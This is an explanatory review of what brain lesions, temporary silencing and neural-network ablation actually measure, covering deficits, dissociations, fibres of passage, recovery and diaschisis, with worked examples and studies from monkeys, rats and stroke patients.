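# What lesions, temporary silencing and ablation measure: acute and chronic knockouts, diaschisis and off-distribution effects

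## What a knockout measures

A knockout experiment removes, silences or overwrites one part of a working system in order to see what changes. Neuroscientists have treated brains this way for about two hundred years. Jean Pierre Flourens was cutting tissue out of animals' brains in the 1820s, and neurologists have long studied patients who lost part of the brain to a stroke or a head wound. Machine learning researchers do the same to artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognition, and call it ablation. (Geneticists use the word "knockout" more narrowly, for disabling a gene.)

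The reasoning is nearly the same across fields. A researcher measures a system's performance on a task, removes a part, measures again, and credits the part with the performance that was lost. If a patient with damage in one spot can no longer produce speech, the researcher infers that the spot produces speech. Bell and Bultitude (2018), in *Methods matter*, a review of lesion techniques for psychologists, treat some intervention of this kind as unavoidable. Recordings can show that activity in a region changes along with a behaviour, but only interfering with the region can show that the behaviour depends on it.

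The measurement after a knockout comes from a system that is missing a part, and the remaining parts may no longer do what they did before. How much this matters depends on what the parts normally receive from one another.

### Neurons and artificial units

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and can respond by firing, which means sending a brief electrical pulse down a thin fibre called an axon. At the far end, the pulse usually releases a chemical onto other neurons. Depending on which neuron releases it, the chemical makes the next cell more likely to fire (excitation) or less likely to fire (inhibition). A neuron fires when excitation outweighs inhibition by enough to cross a threshold.

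Many neurons also fire when nothing in particular is going on. They give the cells they connect to a steady background of input, which helps set how close those cells are to their firing threshold. Silencing a region removes this background along with any specific signals the region was sending. If the silenced cells were inhibitory, the cells downstream may fire more than before.

An artificial network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, which in many networks outputs zero unless the sum is high enough. The output is the unit's activation. A positive weight works like excitation and a negative one like inhibition. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's outputs are good, and in ordinary use the weights then stay fixed.

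A brain that has lost a region may begin to reorganise, while the weights of an ablated network stay the same unless somebody retrains it. Experimenters also have a different kind of control over a network, because they can read any activation and replace it with another number. To ablate a unit, they have to choose that number. Zero is the obvious choice, but it is not always a good one.

### The deficit and its causes

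The quantity that a knockout experiment yields is the deficit:

deficit = P(intact) − P(knockout)

P is any measure of performance, such as the share of correct answers. If a rat presses the correct lever on 90% of trials before an operation and on 65% afterwards, its deficit is 25 percentage points.

Three things determine the size of the measured deficit. The first is the loss of what the part contributed to the outcome while the system ran undisturbed, which is what the researcher hopes to measure. The second is disturbance of the other parts, which have lost an input and may now fire too little, too much or at the wrong times. (Neurologists call this diaschisis when local brain damage disturbs intact regions connected to the damaged one.) The third is compensation, which reduces the deficit instead of adding to it, through any change in the remaining parts that brings performance back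 up.

Bell and Bultitude note that when a function disappears after a lesion, it may have depended on the damaged area or on another area that no longer gets its usual input. The patient's behaviour during testing can look identical in both cases. Researchers also typically test patients days, weeks or even years after the injury, by which time the brain may have reorganised and the patient may have found other ways of doing the task. A small deficit in such a patient is compatible with the damaged region having mattered a great deal or not at all.

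All three are causes of the deficit, but their separate effects need not add up to it. An example small enough to work by hand makes this easier to see.

### A worked example

A unit might have two inputs: a signal, s, which is 0 on half the trials and 1 on the other half, and a constant drive of 1 from a separate component. The unit fires if the sum of its inputs exceeds 1.5. Its response is correct if it fires when s = 1 and does not fire when s = 0.

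With everything intact, the unit receives 2 and fires when s = 1, and receives 1 and stays silent when s = 0, so accuracy is 100%.

If the drive is set to zero, the unit receives 1 at most, so it never reaches its threshold and never fires. It is right on the trials where s = 0 and wrong on all the others, so its accuracy falls by 50 points to 50%, which is chance level. Yet the intact drive had the same value on every trial, so it carried no information about s.

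If the experimenter instead replaces the drive with its mean, accuracy stays at 100%, because the drive is a constant 1 and its mean is also 1. Knocking out the same component therefore produces a deficit of 50 points or none, depending on what replaces it.

Accuracy can also recover over time. If the drive stays at zero, the unit's threshold might fall from 1.5 to 0.5, roughly as a neuron may become more excitable when it loses its input. The unit then receives 1 when s = 1, which exceeds the threshold, and 0 when s = 0, so it fires only when s = 1 and accuracy returns to 100%. If the experimenter then restores the drive, the unit receives at least 1 and fires on every trial, and accuracy drops to 50% again. Someone who first tested the system in this state would find that removing the drive improved accuracy.

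| What the experimenter does | Threshold | Input when s = 0 | Input when s = 1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 100% |
| Sets the drive to zero | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Sets the drive to its mean | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 100% |
| Leaves the drive at zero until the threshold falls | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Restores the drive after that | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Sets the signal to zero | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
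| Sets the signal to its mean | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% |

The last two rows show the effect of replacing a different component, the one that carries s. Replacing it with zero gives the unit a constant input of 1, and replacing it with its mean, 0.5, gives a constant input of 1.5. Neither exceeds the threshold, so the unit never fires and accuracy is 50%. Lowering the threshold would not help, because a unit with constant input either always fires or never fires, and is right half the time either way. Performance could recover only if s reached the unit by another route.

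Someone might object that the drive does contribute, since the unit fails without it. That is true, and "necessary" is a fair word for the drive as long as the threshold stands at 1.5. The mistake comes with the next step, from "the unit fails without it" to "it works out whether s is 1". Neuroscientists call a region permissive if it must be active for a behaviour but supplies no information specific to it, and instructive if it does supply such information or computation. The drive is permissive and the signal is instructive. Zeroing either one produces exactly the same score, so the score cannot separate them. (Replacing the drive with its mean, for its part, would never reveal that the unit needs a drive.)

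The example also shows why the separate effects of a deficit's causes do not add up to the whole deficit. Suppose one component had supplied both the signal and the drive. Setting both to zero lowers accuracy to 50%. Restoring only the drive leaves accuracy at 50% because no signal arrives, and restoring only the signal leaves it there because the total never exceeds 1.5. Losing either one is enough to account for the full 50-point drop, and losing both causes the same drop, so there is no fact about how many of the points belong to each.

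### Dissociations

Neuropsychologists seldom base a claim on one deficit. They look for a dissociation, in which damage to one area impairs function A but spares function B. They prefer a double dissociation, in which damage to another area also impairs B but spares A. In the classic nineteenth-century example, Paul Broca's patients could understand language but could no longer speak properly, while Carl Wernicke's produced jumbled speech and could not understand what others said. Post-mortems found the damage in different places.

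A single deficit might mean only that the patient is drowsy, or that any damage of that size makes hard tasks harder. A double dissociation makes such explanations much less likely, but it doesn't solve the problem of the drive. Suppose there are two copies of the threshold unit, one doing task A and the other task B, each with a constant drive from its own source. Zeroing the drive for A reduces performance on A to 50% and leaves B at 100%, and zeroing the drive for B does the reverse. This is a clean double dissociation between two components that carry no information about either task. It shows that the tasks depend on separable things, but not where each computation happens.

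### Radios and microprocessors

In *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, a reminiscence recorded in 2006, the British psychologist Richard Gregory recalls criticizing this kind of inference in his first paper, at an early meeting on what became artificial intelligence. Removing a part from a radio may make the radio howl, but it does not follow that the part was a howl suppressor. Gregory thought many neurologists made this mistake when they took a symptom that appears after the loss of some tissue as proof that the tissue had been preventing it. On his account, the surviving parts produce the howl, because the removal leaves a modified system in which each part works differently in "a different internal environment".

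Some components in a radio do suppress howling. Removing one of them makes the radio howl, but so can removing a component with a different function, so the howl alone doesn't show which kind was removed. Gregory accepted that functions have locations, with vision, very broadly, in one place and memory in another. He doubted that we could work out what each piece does by cutting pieces away.

Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, tells a similar story about a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers with hammer damage. She picks out the few whose only fault is in the video output, finds that their damage overlaps on the video card, and correctly concludes that the monitor needs the card to work. She does the same for the hard disks and the USB ports until she has a map of the whole machine, but she still does not know how a computer computes.

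In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out the experiment on a simulated MOS 6502, the chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed all 3,510 of its main switching transistors, accurately enough for a simulated copy to run the original games. Jonas and Kording chose three games as the chip's "behaviours": Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They then disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

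Damaging any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference to any game, while damaging any one of 1,560 others stopped all three. Another 200 transistors were needed for two of the games and 186 for just one. (The published figures add up to 3,511, one too many.) Jonas and Kording call the usual inference, that each of those 186 is specific to a single game such as Donkey Kong, "grossly misleading". The transistors make up simple circuits, such as adders, which sum binary digits and have nothing to do with any particular game. Presumably a game survives the loss of a circuit that it doesn't use while starting up.

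Engineers explain the chip by its organisation. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the circuits that carry it out, for example by adding the contents of two registers (small stores that hold one number each) and keeping the result. The lesion counts don't show this organisation. A transistor in an adder and one in the clock that times every step could both be among the 1,560, and the data would not distinguish them.

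Jonas and Kording forced each transistor's input high, which left it permanently switched on, rather than removing it. This matters for the threshold example because a transistor stuck on still affects the circuits around it. Some of the failures may therefore reflect those effects and not the absence of the transistor's normal work. Forcing the transistors off might well have produced a different list.

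In other respects the chip is easier to study than any brain. It behaves the same way every time, the experimenter can target exactly one transistor, and nothing in it reorganises after the damage. In Science News' 2016 article on the work, *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, called the comparison "provocative, but misleading", partly because brains change as they learn and have a great deal of redundancy, so other circuits can take over when one fails. That is a good reason not to apply the counts to brains, but it does little to defend the inference, because where a second circuit can take over, removing a region that does important work every day may cause no deficit.

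A better defence of lesion studies is that they can remove more than a single component. Few neuroscientists expect one neuron in a mammal's brain to have an identifiable function, and Jonas and Kording concede that destroying something larger, such as the console's entire graphics chip, might roughly separate functions, though they would not call the result understanding. They suggest controlling the task instead. They argue that the lesions could have been more informative if the processor had performed the same arithmetic operation at every step, but that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to find a behaviour that uses only one brain function. Even a chip that did nothing except add would fail whenever its clock stopped, so the clock would still count as a part needed for addition.

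## Permanent lesions and recovery from them

Jonas and Kording could disable one transistor without damaging its neighbours, but nobody can do this with a brain region. A lesion, an area of destroyed tissue, nearly always includes more than the region the researcher wants to study, and the brain usually has days or weeks to adjust before testing starts. How much extra tissue is damaged and how long the brain has to adjust depend on how the lesion came about.

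### How lesions are made

The oldest method is to remove the tissue. In aspiration, a surgeon opens the skull, folds back the membrane over the brain, and removes tissue with suction and a heated tip. This removes everything in the target, including neurons' cell bodies, supporting cells and any axons. Bell and Bultitude describe it as the only common method that can remove a large area of cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and let the surgeon confirm that nearly all of it is gone. But the grey matter, which holds the cell bodies, looks much like the white matter beneath it, which is mostly axons, so a surgeon who wants to be sure of removing all the grey matter will probably take some white matter too.

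Excitotoxic lesions avoid much of this problem. The surgeon injects a poison, such as ibotenic acid, that overstimulates neurons' receptors for the chemical glutamate. Calcium builds up inside the cells and they die. The poison mostly spares fibres of passage, the axons that run through a region without starting or ending there, because the receptors sit mainly on cell bodies and the branches that receive signals. A needle can also reach deep structures that a surgeon could not remove without destroying the tissue above them. However, nobody can watch the poison spread, so the edge of the lesion stays uncertain until a scan or a post-mortem. After either kind of operation, the animal needs a few days to a few weeks to recover before testing.

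An electrolytic lesion is made by passing a current between two electrodes, which kills the tissue around them, including axons. Bray, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *Neuroelectrophysiology-compatible electrolytic lesioning*, did this through a grid of electrodes already implanted for recording. In a living pig, 150 microamperes for one minute damaged a cone of cortex 3.5 mm wide at the surface and about 2 mm deep. Neurons just outside the cone looked healthy, and some inside it survived. The researchers then made fourteen lesions in two awake macaques, each with less than a minute of current. Since the animal needs no surgery or sedation on the day of the lesion, testing can resume within minutes, which is very unusual for a permanent lesion.

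In people, most lesions come from strokes and head injuries. A stroke kills tissue that has lost its blood supply, so the damage follows the arteries rather than the borders between regions. Strokes involve the middle cerebral artery more often than the posterior one, so some regions are damaged far more often than others. Head injuries can damage any region. Both strokes and head injuries also damage axons, and testing rarely starts within the first few days. In patients who have had surgery for epilepsy, years of seizures may have changed the brain before the operation.

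### Fibres of passage

The orbitofrontal cortex lies on the underside of the frontal lobes, above the eyes. For decades, many neuroscientists thought that it suppressed responses that no longer brought a reward. Much of their evidence came from reversal learning. A monkey learns that one of two objects always hides food. Once it reliably picks that object, the experimenter moves the food to the other one, and the monkey has to switch. Monkeys with aspiration lesions of the orbitofrontal cortex made many more errors after the food was moved. They were also unusually willing to reach past a toy snake to get food.

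Rudebeck, Saunders and colleagues (2013), in *Prefrontal mechanisms of behavioral flexibility, emotion regulation and value updating*, repeated these tests with fibre-sparing lesions. They gave seven macaques excitotoxic injections, 92 per hemisphere on average, which destroyed about 77% of the region. They compared these animals with twelve unoperated macaques and with three macaques from the laboratory's earlier studies, which had aspiration lesions of similar size and position. Over nine reversals, the injected monkeys switched as quickly as the unoperated ones, while those with aspiration lesions did far worse. The injected monkeys also hesitated as long as normal monkeys before reaching past a snake.

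A third test makes it unlikely that the injections simply did less damage. The monkeys learned which of two foods lay under each of 60 objects, and then ate as much as they wanted of one food. Intact monkeys then chose objects that hid the other food. Monkeys with either kind of lesion shifted their choices much less, and the two groups did not differ. The test also isn't just more sensitive to frontal damage in general, because lesions of the nearby ventral prefrontal cortex have the opposite effects, impairing reversal learning and sparing this kind of choice.

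Rudebeck and colleagues then tried to produce the classic deficit by cutting the fibres. They operated on three monkeys, two of them previously unoperated, and removed a 3 mm wide strip of cortex at the back of the region, where axons pass between the frontal lobe and other parts of the brain. These monkeys made about as many reversal errors as monkeys that had lost the whole region to aspiration, even though they had already practised the task. They also reached readily past a moving toy snake. The sample was small, and the strip contained cell bodies as well as axons. Losing those few cells is a poor explanation for the deficit, though, because the injections had killed most of the region's cells without causing it.

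It is less clear which axons matter. In *Aspiration removal of orbitofrontal cortex disrupts cholinergic fibers of passage*, Eldridge, Mohanty and colleagues (2024) aspirated the orbitofrontal cortex on one side in three macaques. They then stained the brains for an enzyme that marks axons releasing acetylcholine, a chemical that adjusts how other neurons respond. On the operated side, they found less of the enzyme in the front part of the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. They did not test behaviour, so the link to reversal learning is indirect.

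The damage may well extend beyond the lesion. Sallet, Noonan and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral flexibility is associated with changes in structure and function*, scanned two macaques with aspiration lesions and found altered structure in several frontal areas outside the lesion. The same areas had changed in nine other macaques as they learned reversal tasks.

The result also may not hold in every species. Researchers have reported reversal deficits in rats and marmosets even after fibre-sparing lesions. These may not be the same deficit as the one seen in macaques after aspiration lesions, because they are often brief and confined to the first few reversals, whereas the macaque deficit appears around the third or fourth reversal and lasts.

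### The hippocampus and its neighbours

A lesion can also destroy neighbouring cortex. The best-known case began with H.M., a man with epilepsy. A surgeon removed much of the inner part of both his temporal lobes, and afterwards he could no longer form lasting new memories of events. The operation had removed large parts of the hippocampus and the amygdala, so these structures seemed responsible.

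Mortimer Mishkin removed the amygdala, the hippocampus or both in monkeys. As Bell and Bultitude recount, removing either structure caused only a mild deficit in recognising objects, but removing both caused a severe one. Each structure seemed able to partly compensate for the other. However, surgeons could not aspirate them without damaging the rhinal cortex, which lies next to both. Presumably each single operation removed some of this cortex and the combined operation removed more, which would produce the same pattern.

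*Quality Controls* (2024) is Murray's first-hand account of how experiments published between 1983 and 1998 overturned the original conclusion. The monkeys saw an object, waited, and then earned food by choosing a new object over it. Lesions of the rhinal cortex alone caused a severe impairment. Ibotenic acid lesions of both the hippocampus and the amygdala, which spared the rhinal cortex, had no effect. So neither structure is necessary for this task, though Murray also asks whether the task measures recognition memory. After H.M.'s death, anatomists found that parts of his hippocampus and amygdala had survived and that he had white matter damage, so his case had never isolated the two structures.

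### Degeneration after a lesion

Even a lesion confined to its intended area can kill neurons elsewhere. The thalamus sends axons to most of the cortex, and when a lesion destroys the cells on which these axons end, the thalamic neurons often shrink or die over the following days and weeks. Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022), in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, describe this in the medial geniculate body, the part of the thalamus that supplies the auditory cortex. Cells there degenerate so regularly after removal of the primary auditory cortex that their loss is a hallmark of a successful lesion. A fibre-sparing injection may not prevent this, because the thalamic axons still lose their target cells.

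A hearing test several months after the primary auditory cortex is destroyed measures an animal that has also lost part of its thalamus. The thalamic loss is permanent, unlike diaschisis, which may pass. If some of the lost thalamic cells also supplied other areas, those areas lack an input too, and the test may overstate what the auditory cortex contributed.

### Routes to recovery

Animals and patients often improve after a permanent lesion, for several reasons. The simplest is that the effects of the operation wear off. Pain, swelling and drowsiness can lower performance, and they pass whether or not the surgeon removed anything that mattered for the task. Comparison with animals that had a similar operation elsewhere in the brain shows how much of the early deficit is due to surgery.

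Neurons that lose an input may also adjust until their activity returns to its usual level. Neuroscientists call this homeostatic regulation, and the threshold unit recovered from losing its drive in much the same way. This kind of recovery does not depend on practising the task. It probably explains why a zebra finch that loses the song nucleus Nif sings normally again within a couple of days.

A lesion may destroy what an animal had learned about a task while leaving it able to learn the task again. The animal then needs practice to relearn it, and its scores climb with training much as they did the first time.

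Sometimes scores recover because the animal has found another way to get the right answer. Slonina and colleagues give the example of telling a rising tone from a falling one. If both tones cover exactly the same frequencies, the animal has to follow the change over time, and damage to the auditory cortex severely impairs its performance. If the frequencies overlap only partly, the animal can go by the first or last frequency it hears, and the impairment is mild. An experimenter can test for such a shortcut by changing the sounds so that it no longer works.

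Finally, another region can take over. In monkeys, both the frontal eye field in the cortex and the superior colliculus in the midbrain can start a rapid eye movement. A monkey that loses one has trouble for a while and then recovers, but a monkey that loses both has a lasting deficit. This might suggest two independent routes, either of which is normally enough.

Bell and Bultitude describe an experiment that contradicts this. Researchers numbed the colliculus with lidocaine and then electrically stimulated the frontal eye field, which normally makes the eyes move. Only about half of the stimulations produced an eye movement, and the eyes landed in abnormally variable places. Apparently, it takes time before the frontal eye field can move the eyes normally without the colliculus.

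### Motion perception after damage to MT

More than 90% of neurons in the middle temporal area (MT), a visual region, respond more to some directions of motion than to others. Newsome and Paré damaged MT in macaques in 1988, and *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes the effects.

The monkeys stared at a fixed point while dots flickered in a circle off to one side. Some of the dots moved together, either up or down, and the rest appeared at random places. Each monkey reported the direction by looking at one of two lights. The experimenters varied the share of dots that moved together. The threshold was the share at which the monkey was right 82% of the time, so a higher threshold means worse motion perception.

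They then injected ibotenic acid at the point in MT that corresponds to that part of the visual field, killing cells in 2–3 square millimetres of cortex. The next day, the monkey's thresholds were three to eight times as high as before. Each hemisphere handles the opposite half of the visual field, and thresholds in the half handled by the undamaged hemisphere had not changed. The monkey was also no worse at judging the orientation of faint stationary stripes in the affected part of the field. A second monkey showed the same pattern. These comparisons rule out drowsiness, poor motivation and general loss of vision as causes.

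With daily practice, the monkey returned to its old thresholds within a week. Newsome and colleagues attribute this partly to the small size of the lesion, which spared most of MT. In another monkey they destroyed all of MT on one side. Its thresholds never returned to normal, but the permanent deficit was smaller than the one in the first week, so pathways outside MT must have contributed to the recovery.

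Practice seems to matter for recovering motion perception. Rudolph and Pasternak (1999, *Transient and permanent deficits in motion perception after lesions*) damaged MT and the neighbouring area MST in two macaques. Thresholds improved only with extensive testing in the affected part of the visual field, and even after long training the monkeys still had trouble picking out motion from noise.

By contrast, Yamasaki and Wurtz (1991), in *Recovery of function after lesions in the superior temporal sulcus*, found that monkeys usually regained the ability to follow a moving target with their eyes within days or weeks, whether the lesion was made with one of two toxins or an electric current. Limiting three monkeys' view of motion after the lesion, with a mask or a slowly flashing light, slowed one aspect of recovery in one monkey and had little effect in the other two. When all of MT and nearly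 all of MST were removed, recovery was still incomplete after seven months. Evidently, recovery from damage to the same tissue can happen in different ways, depending on the task.

Anyone who had first tested the monkey with the small lesion after a week would have found no deficit, and might have concluded that this patch of MT did nothing for motion perception. The test on the first day shows that the monkey had depended on it until the lesion. (Even a test on the first day may miss adjustments that take only hours.)

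The same caution applies to the orbitofrontal experiment. Rudebeck and colleagues ran two other tests first, so the reversal tests began at least 26 days after surgery. The results from the injected monkeys show that a macaque can manage reversals without most of its orbitofrontal cortex. Rudebeck and colleagues allow that the intact region may still play a minor part that other areas can take over when the region is missing.

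Some researchers take recovery as a sign that the lost region was permissive. This is a reasonable guess, because a general drive should be easier to replace than specific information. Slonina and colleagues doubt that it is reliable, because another circuit may learn to do what a lost instructive region did.

A lasting deficit doesn't prove that the damaged area performs the lost function, either. Macaques whose orbitofrontal cortex was removed by aspiration have lasting trouble with reversals, but the loss of neurons there is not the cause. The neurotoxin used in MT spared passing fibres, and the deficit was specific to motion, but Newsome and colleagues still considered it possible that MT only supplied "a tonic, nonspecific drive" to another area that computed the direction. If nothing else could replace that drive, losing it would also cause a permanent deficit.

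It took other experiments to address whether MT supplies information about direction or only a nonspecific drive. Recordings showed that MT neurons carry enough information for the task. The responses of one neuron could have been used to distinguish the two directions with 4.4% of the dots moving together, while the monkey needed 6.1%. Weak electrical stimulation of a small cluster of MT neurons also made monkeys more likely to report the direction those neurons preferred. A nonspecific drive would not be expected to favour one direction over the other.

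## Diaschisis: remote effects of local brain damage

Newsome and colleagues could not rule out, from the lesions alone, that MT only kept another area working and that damaging MT had silenced that area remotely. Physicians worried about such effects long before anyone could record from a neuron. In 1861, the American John Call Dalton reported that pigeons lost their coordination after damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, and later regained it. *The Monakow Concept of Diaschisis* (Finger, Koehler and Jagella, 2004) describes two explanations that Dalton considered. The rest of the cerebellum might have taken over from the damaged part, or the injury might have temporarily stopped the rest from working. If the second explanation is right, the early deficit makes the damaged part seem more important for coordination than it was.

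### Monakow's idea

Constantin von Monakow, a Russian-born neurologist who worked in Zurich, named the second explanation diaschisis and gave it a mechanism. As late as 1897, he had attributed most temporary symptoms to swelling and pressure. Many sources, including *Diaschisis* (Carrera and Tononi, 2014), date the name to 1914, but Finger and colleagues trace it to a 1902 publication. The mature definition dates from 1914, when Monakow published a book on localisation in the cortex.

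Under the mature definition, diaschisis affects tissue that is itself intact and that normally receives axons from the damaged area. Cut off from this input, the tissue stops responding, and in most cases it starts again within hours or days. Monakow kept this apart from swelling and poor circulation, which have more widespread effects and do not follow particular connections. He also insisted that diaschisis was a loss of excitability and had nothing to do with inhibition. (He found it hard to accept that inhibitory fibres existed at all.)

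Most right-handed people depend on the left hemisphere for speech, yet a sudden injury to the right hemisphere can disrupt their speech for a while. Monakow used diaschisis to explain such cases, proposing that the injury deprives the matching area on the left of input.

He also concluded that the place where damage produces a symptom need not be the place that performs the lost function, so researchers should rely on the symptoms that remain after diaschisis has passed. He warned that even these symptoms could mislead, because distant areas would still lack some of their input.

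This advice conflicts with the MT experiment, where waiting a week would have hidden the deficit. An early test may count the effects of diaschisis as part of the lost function, but a late test may miss both those effects and a real contribution from the damaged area, so no single testing day avoids both problems.

Monakow later accepted that diaschisis could last indefinitely, and that it could develop slowly if the damage did. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, among others, thought these additions made the theory less elegant. They also make it harder to test, because if diaschisis can explain both the symptoms that fade and those that stay, recovery no longer counts as evidence for it.

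### Four kinds of remote change

Monakow inferred diaschisis from behaviour. Direct measurements in patients began in the 1960s, and scanners that could map energy use across the whole brain followed in the late 1970s. Carrera and Tononi sort the findings into four types.

| Type | What changes away from the lesion | Measured example |
|---|---|---|
| At rest | An intact region uses less energy while the person does nothing in particular | After a stroke in the left anterior thalamus, a patient with severe memory loss used less glucose in the posterior cingulate cortex |
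| Functional | An intact region responds abnormally to a task or stimulus | After damage to the left putamen, deep in the brain, a patient's right cerebellum was underactive during movements of the right hand but normal at rest |
| Connectional | The activity of two regions becomes more or less closely coupled | In 11 patients with right-hemisphere strokes, matching parietal areas on the two sides became less coupled, and later recovered |
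| Connectomal | The organisation of the whole network changes | Three days after a stroke, rats' touch network had a more pronounced "small-world" layout (tight clusters with few links between them), which returned to normal within two months |

Functional diaschisis can depend on the task. Cathy Price and colleagues scanned four patients with damage to Broca's area while they read. An undamaged region low in the temporal lobe responded less than normal. But in one patient, the same region responded during a task about meaning. So the region could still work, and during reading it probably lacked input from Broca's area. This doesn't fit Monakow's account well, because a region that had lost its excitability should fail on every task.

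A man known as SM shows a similar pattern. He has so much trouble recognising objects that damage to both hemispheres at first seemed likely, but a scan showed a single lesion of about one cubic centimetre in the right hemisphere. The matching region on the left responded normally when he looked at objects but abnormally when he had to tell them apart.

In *Lesion-network mapping in task-dependent frequencies uncovers remote consequences of focal damage* (2025), Chamanzar, Freud and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of SM and five people without brain damage while they viewed pictures of objects, some of them cut into squares and shuffled. They measured how strongly the brain's response depended on the amount of shuffling. In SM, this dependence was weaker than normal at most frequencies around the lesion, but only between 4 and 8 Hz in the left hemisphere.

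SM injured his head in a car crash at 18 and was 47 when he took part in the study, so his case isn't an example of a remote effect that wears off quickly. His left hemisphere also may not be intact, because such injuries can tear axons far from any damage that shows up on a scan.

### From lost input to lower activity

Almost all the long axons between distant areas of the human cortex are excitatory, so *Excitatory-Inhibitory Homeostasis and Diaschisis* (Páscoa dos Santos and Verschure, 2022) starts its account of diaschisis from a loss of excitation. When a stroke kills the neurons that send these axons, the areas they reach immediately lose some of their excitatory input. Neurons there are then further below their firing threshold and fire less. Because signalling takes energy, these areas use less glucose and oxygen, and blood flow usually falls to match.

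Most scans measure only the last steps of this chain, and blood flow can change less than firing does. In experiments on rats that Carrera and Tononi review, a stroke in the left cortex reduced firing in the right cortex and the cerebellum significantly more than it reduced blood flow. In another rat study, the thalamus and striatum on the side of the stroke used less energy, but the drop in their blood flow was not statistically significant. A normal blood-flow scan therefore doesn't show that a region is working normally.

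Some remote regions become too responsive instead. The axons that cross between the hemispheres are excitatory, but some of them excite local inhibitory neurons, so losing them can make the cells those neurons inhibited more active. In animals, the response to touch in the opposite hemisphere can grow within minutes of a stroke, even if the region's resting energy use doesn't change. Carrera and Tononi call this diaschisis, though Monakow would not have. If a region fails because other areas inhibit it too strongly, damaging the source of the inhibition might restore the lost behaviour, and a second lesion occasionally does.

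Over the next days and weeks, many regions adjust. Páscoa dos Santos and Verschure propose that homeostatic regulation makes up for the lost excitation, largely by weakening inhibition. In one study of stroke patients, the number of available receptors for GABA, the brain's main inhibitory chemical, fell between one and three months after the stroke, and patients with larger decreases had regained more movement. Other results fit this proposal less well; one study found normal densities of both inhibitory and excitatory receptors everywhere in the cortex except next to the lesion.

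Monakow thought diaschisis wore off passively, whereas homeostatic regulation is a form of compensation. Performance improves either way, so the two cannot be distinguished by behaviour alone, but they leave the remote region in different states. If the region has compensated, its neurons will be more excitable than before the injury, and restoring the old input would overdrive them, as it did the threshold unit.

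Other regions get worse, as the thalamus does when it loses its cortical targets. *Out of the core* (Koukalova, Chmelova and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that changes in remote areas can first appear days or even months after a stroke and sometimes include structural damage. Diaschisis should be strongest at the start and then shrink, so timing can help distinguish it from degeneration. In some patients, the cortex opposite the stroke began to use less energy only after days or weeks, while their symptoms were improving. Carrera and Tononi suspect that this was degeneration.

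### Crossed cerebellar diaschisis

The best-studied remote effect runs from the cortex to the opposite half of the cerebellum. Neurons in the cortex send excitatory axons to the pons, a part of the brainstem, on the same side. Neurons in the pons then send axons across the midline into the opposite half of the cerebellum. Damage to the left cortex, or to its axons on their way to the pons, therefore deprives the right half of the cerebellum of input. In 1981, Jean-Claude Baron and colleagues reported the result, which was lower blood flow and energy use in the half of the cerebellum opposite a stroke.

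Tissue next to a stroke may be less active simply because it is short of blood. But the cerebellum has its own arteries, so a blocked artery in the left hemisphere does not cut off blood to the cerebellum's right half. An effect that travels along axons is a much better explanation for reduced activity there.

The cerebellum also sends signals back to the cortex, through the deep cerebellar nuclei and then the thalamus. Sheng, Jia and Naeije (2026), in *Diaschisis as Cerebello-Cortical Loop Dysfunction in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, argue that an underactive cerebellum disturbs the rest of this loop and so adds to the patient's deficit. They cite research that links age-related decline in movement to slower firing of Purkinje cells, which carry the output of the cerebellar cortex. Few cerebellar neurons had died, and raising the firing rate improved movement. This makes their proposal plausible,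 but the decline in that research came from ageing, and the drop in firing after a stroke may not be large enough to have the same effect.

### How often scans detect it

Jia, Sheng and Naeije (2025), in *Prevalence and Imaging Correlates of Cerebral Diaschisis After Ischemic Stroke*, pooled 66 studies of 3,021 patients whose strokes came from blocked blood vessels. They counted any drop in blood flow, energy use or activity in an intact region connected to the damaged area as diaschisis, and found it in 53% of patients overall.

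The figure varied little by type of diaschisis. It was 49% for crossed cerebellar diaschisis, 52% for diaschisis in the thalamus on the side of the stroke, and 52% for all other types together. The thalamic figure is much less certain (95% confidence interval 35% to 69%) because only eight studies looked at the thalamus, compared with 61 for the cerebellum.

The imaging method made a larger difference.

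| Method | What it measures | Studies | Patients with diaschisis (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arterial spin labelling MRI | Blood flow, by magnetically labelling the blood | 4 | 67% (48–86%) |
| PET | Energy use or blood flow, with a radioactive tracer | 14 | 58% (46–70%) |
| Xenon CT | Blood flow, with xenon gas | 2 | 55% (6–104%) |
| SPECT | Blood flow, with a radioactive tracer | 30 | 53% (45–60%) |
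| CT perfusion | Blood flow, with X-rays | 10 | 49% (40–59%) |
| Functional MRI | Changes in blood oxygen | 3 | 42% (31–52%) |
| Contrast perfusion MRI | Blood flow, with an injected contrast agent | 3 | 28% (9–48%) |

(The upper limit of 104% is impossible, of course. The two xenon studies had 38 patients between them.)

Jia and colleagues attribute most of the variation to differences in what each method measures. Contrast MRI may miss regions where energy use has fallen but blood flow has not, which would fit the rat experiments. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because arterial spin labelling also measures blood flow and gave the highest figure.

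The patients differed too. The one arterial spin labelling study of strokes in large arteries found diaschisis in 86% of patients, compared with 60% in the other three studies using that method. None of the contrast MRI studies concerned large-artery strokes, so their low figure may partly reflect smaller strokes. Researchers also have no agreed threshold for how far blood flow or energy use must fall before a region counts as affected, and estimates for crossed cerebellar diaschisis alone range from 16% to 91%. Jia and colleagues therefore treat 53% as an average across methods and patients, not as the rate to expect in any particular hospital.

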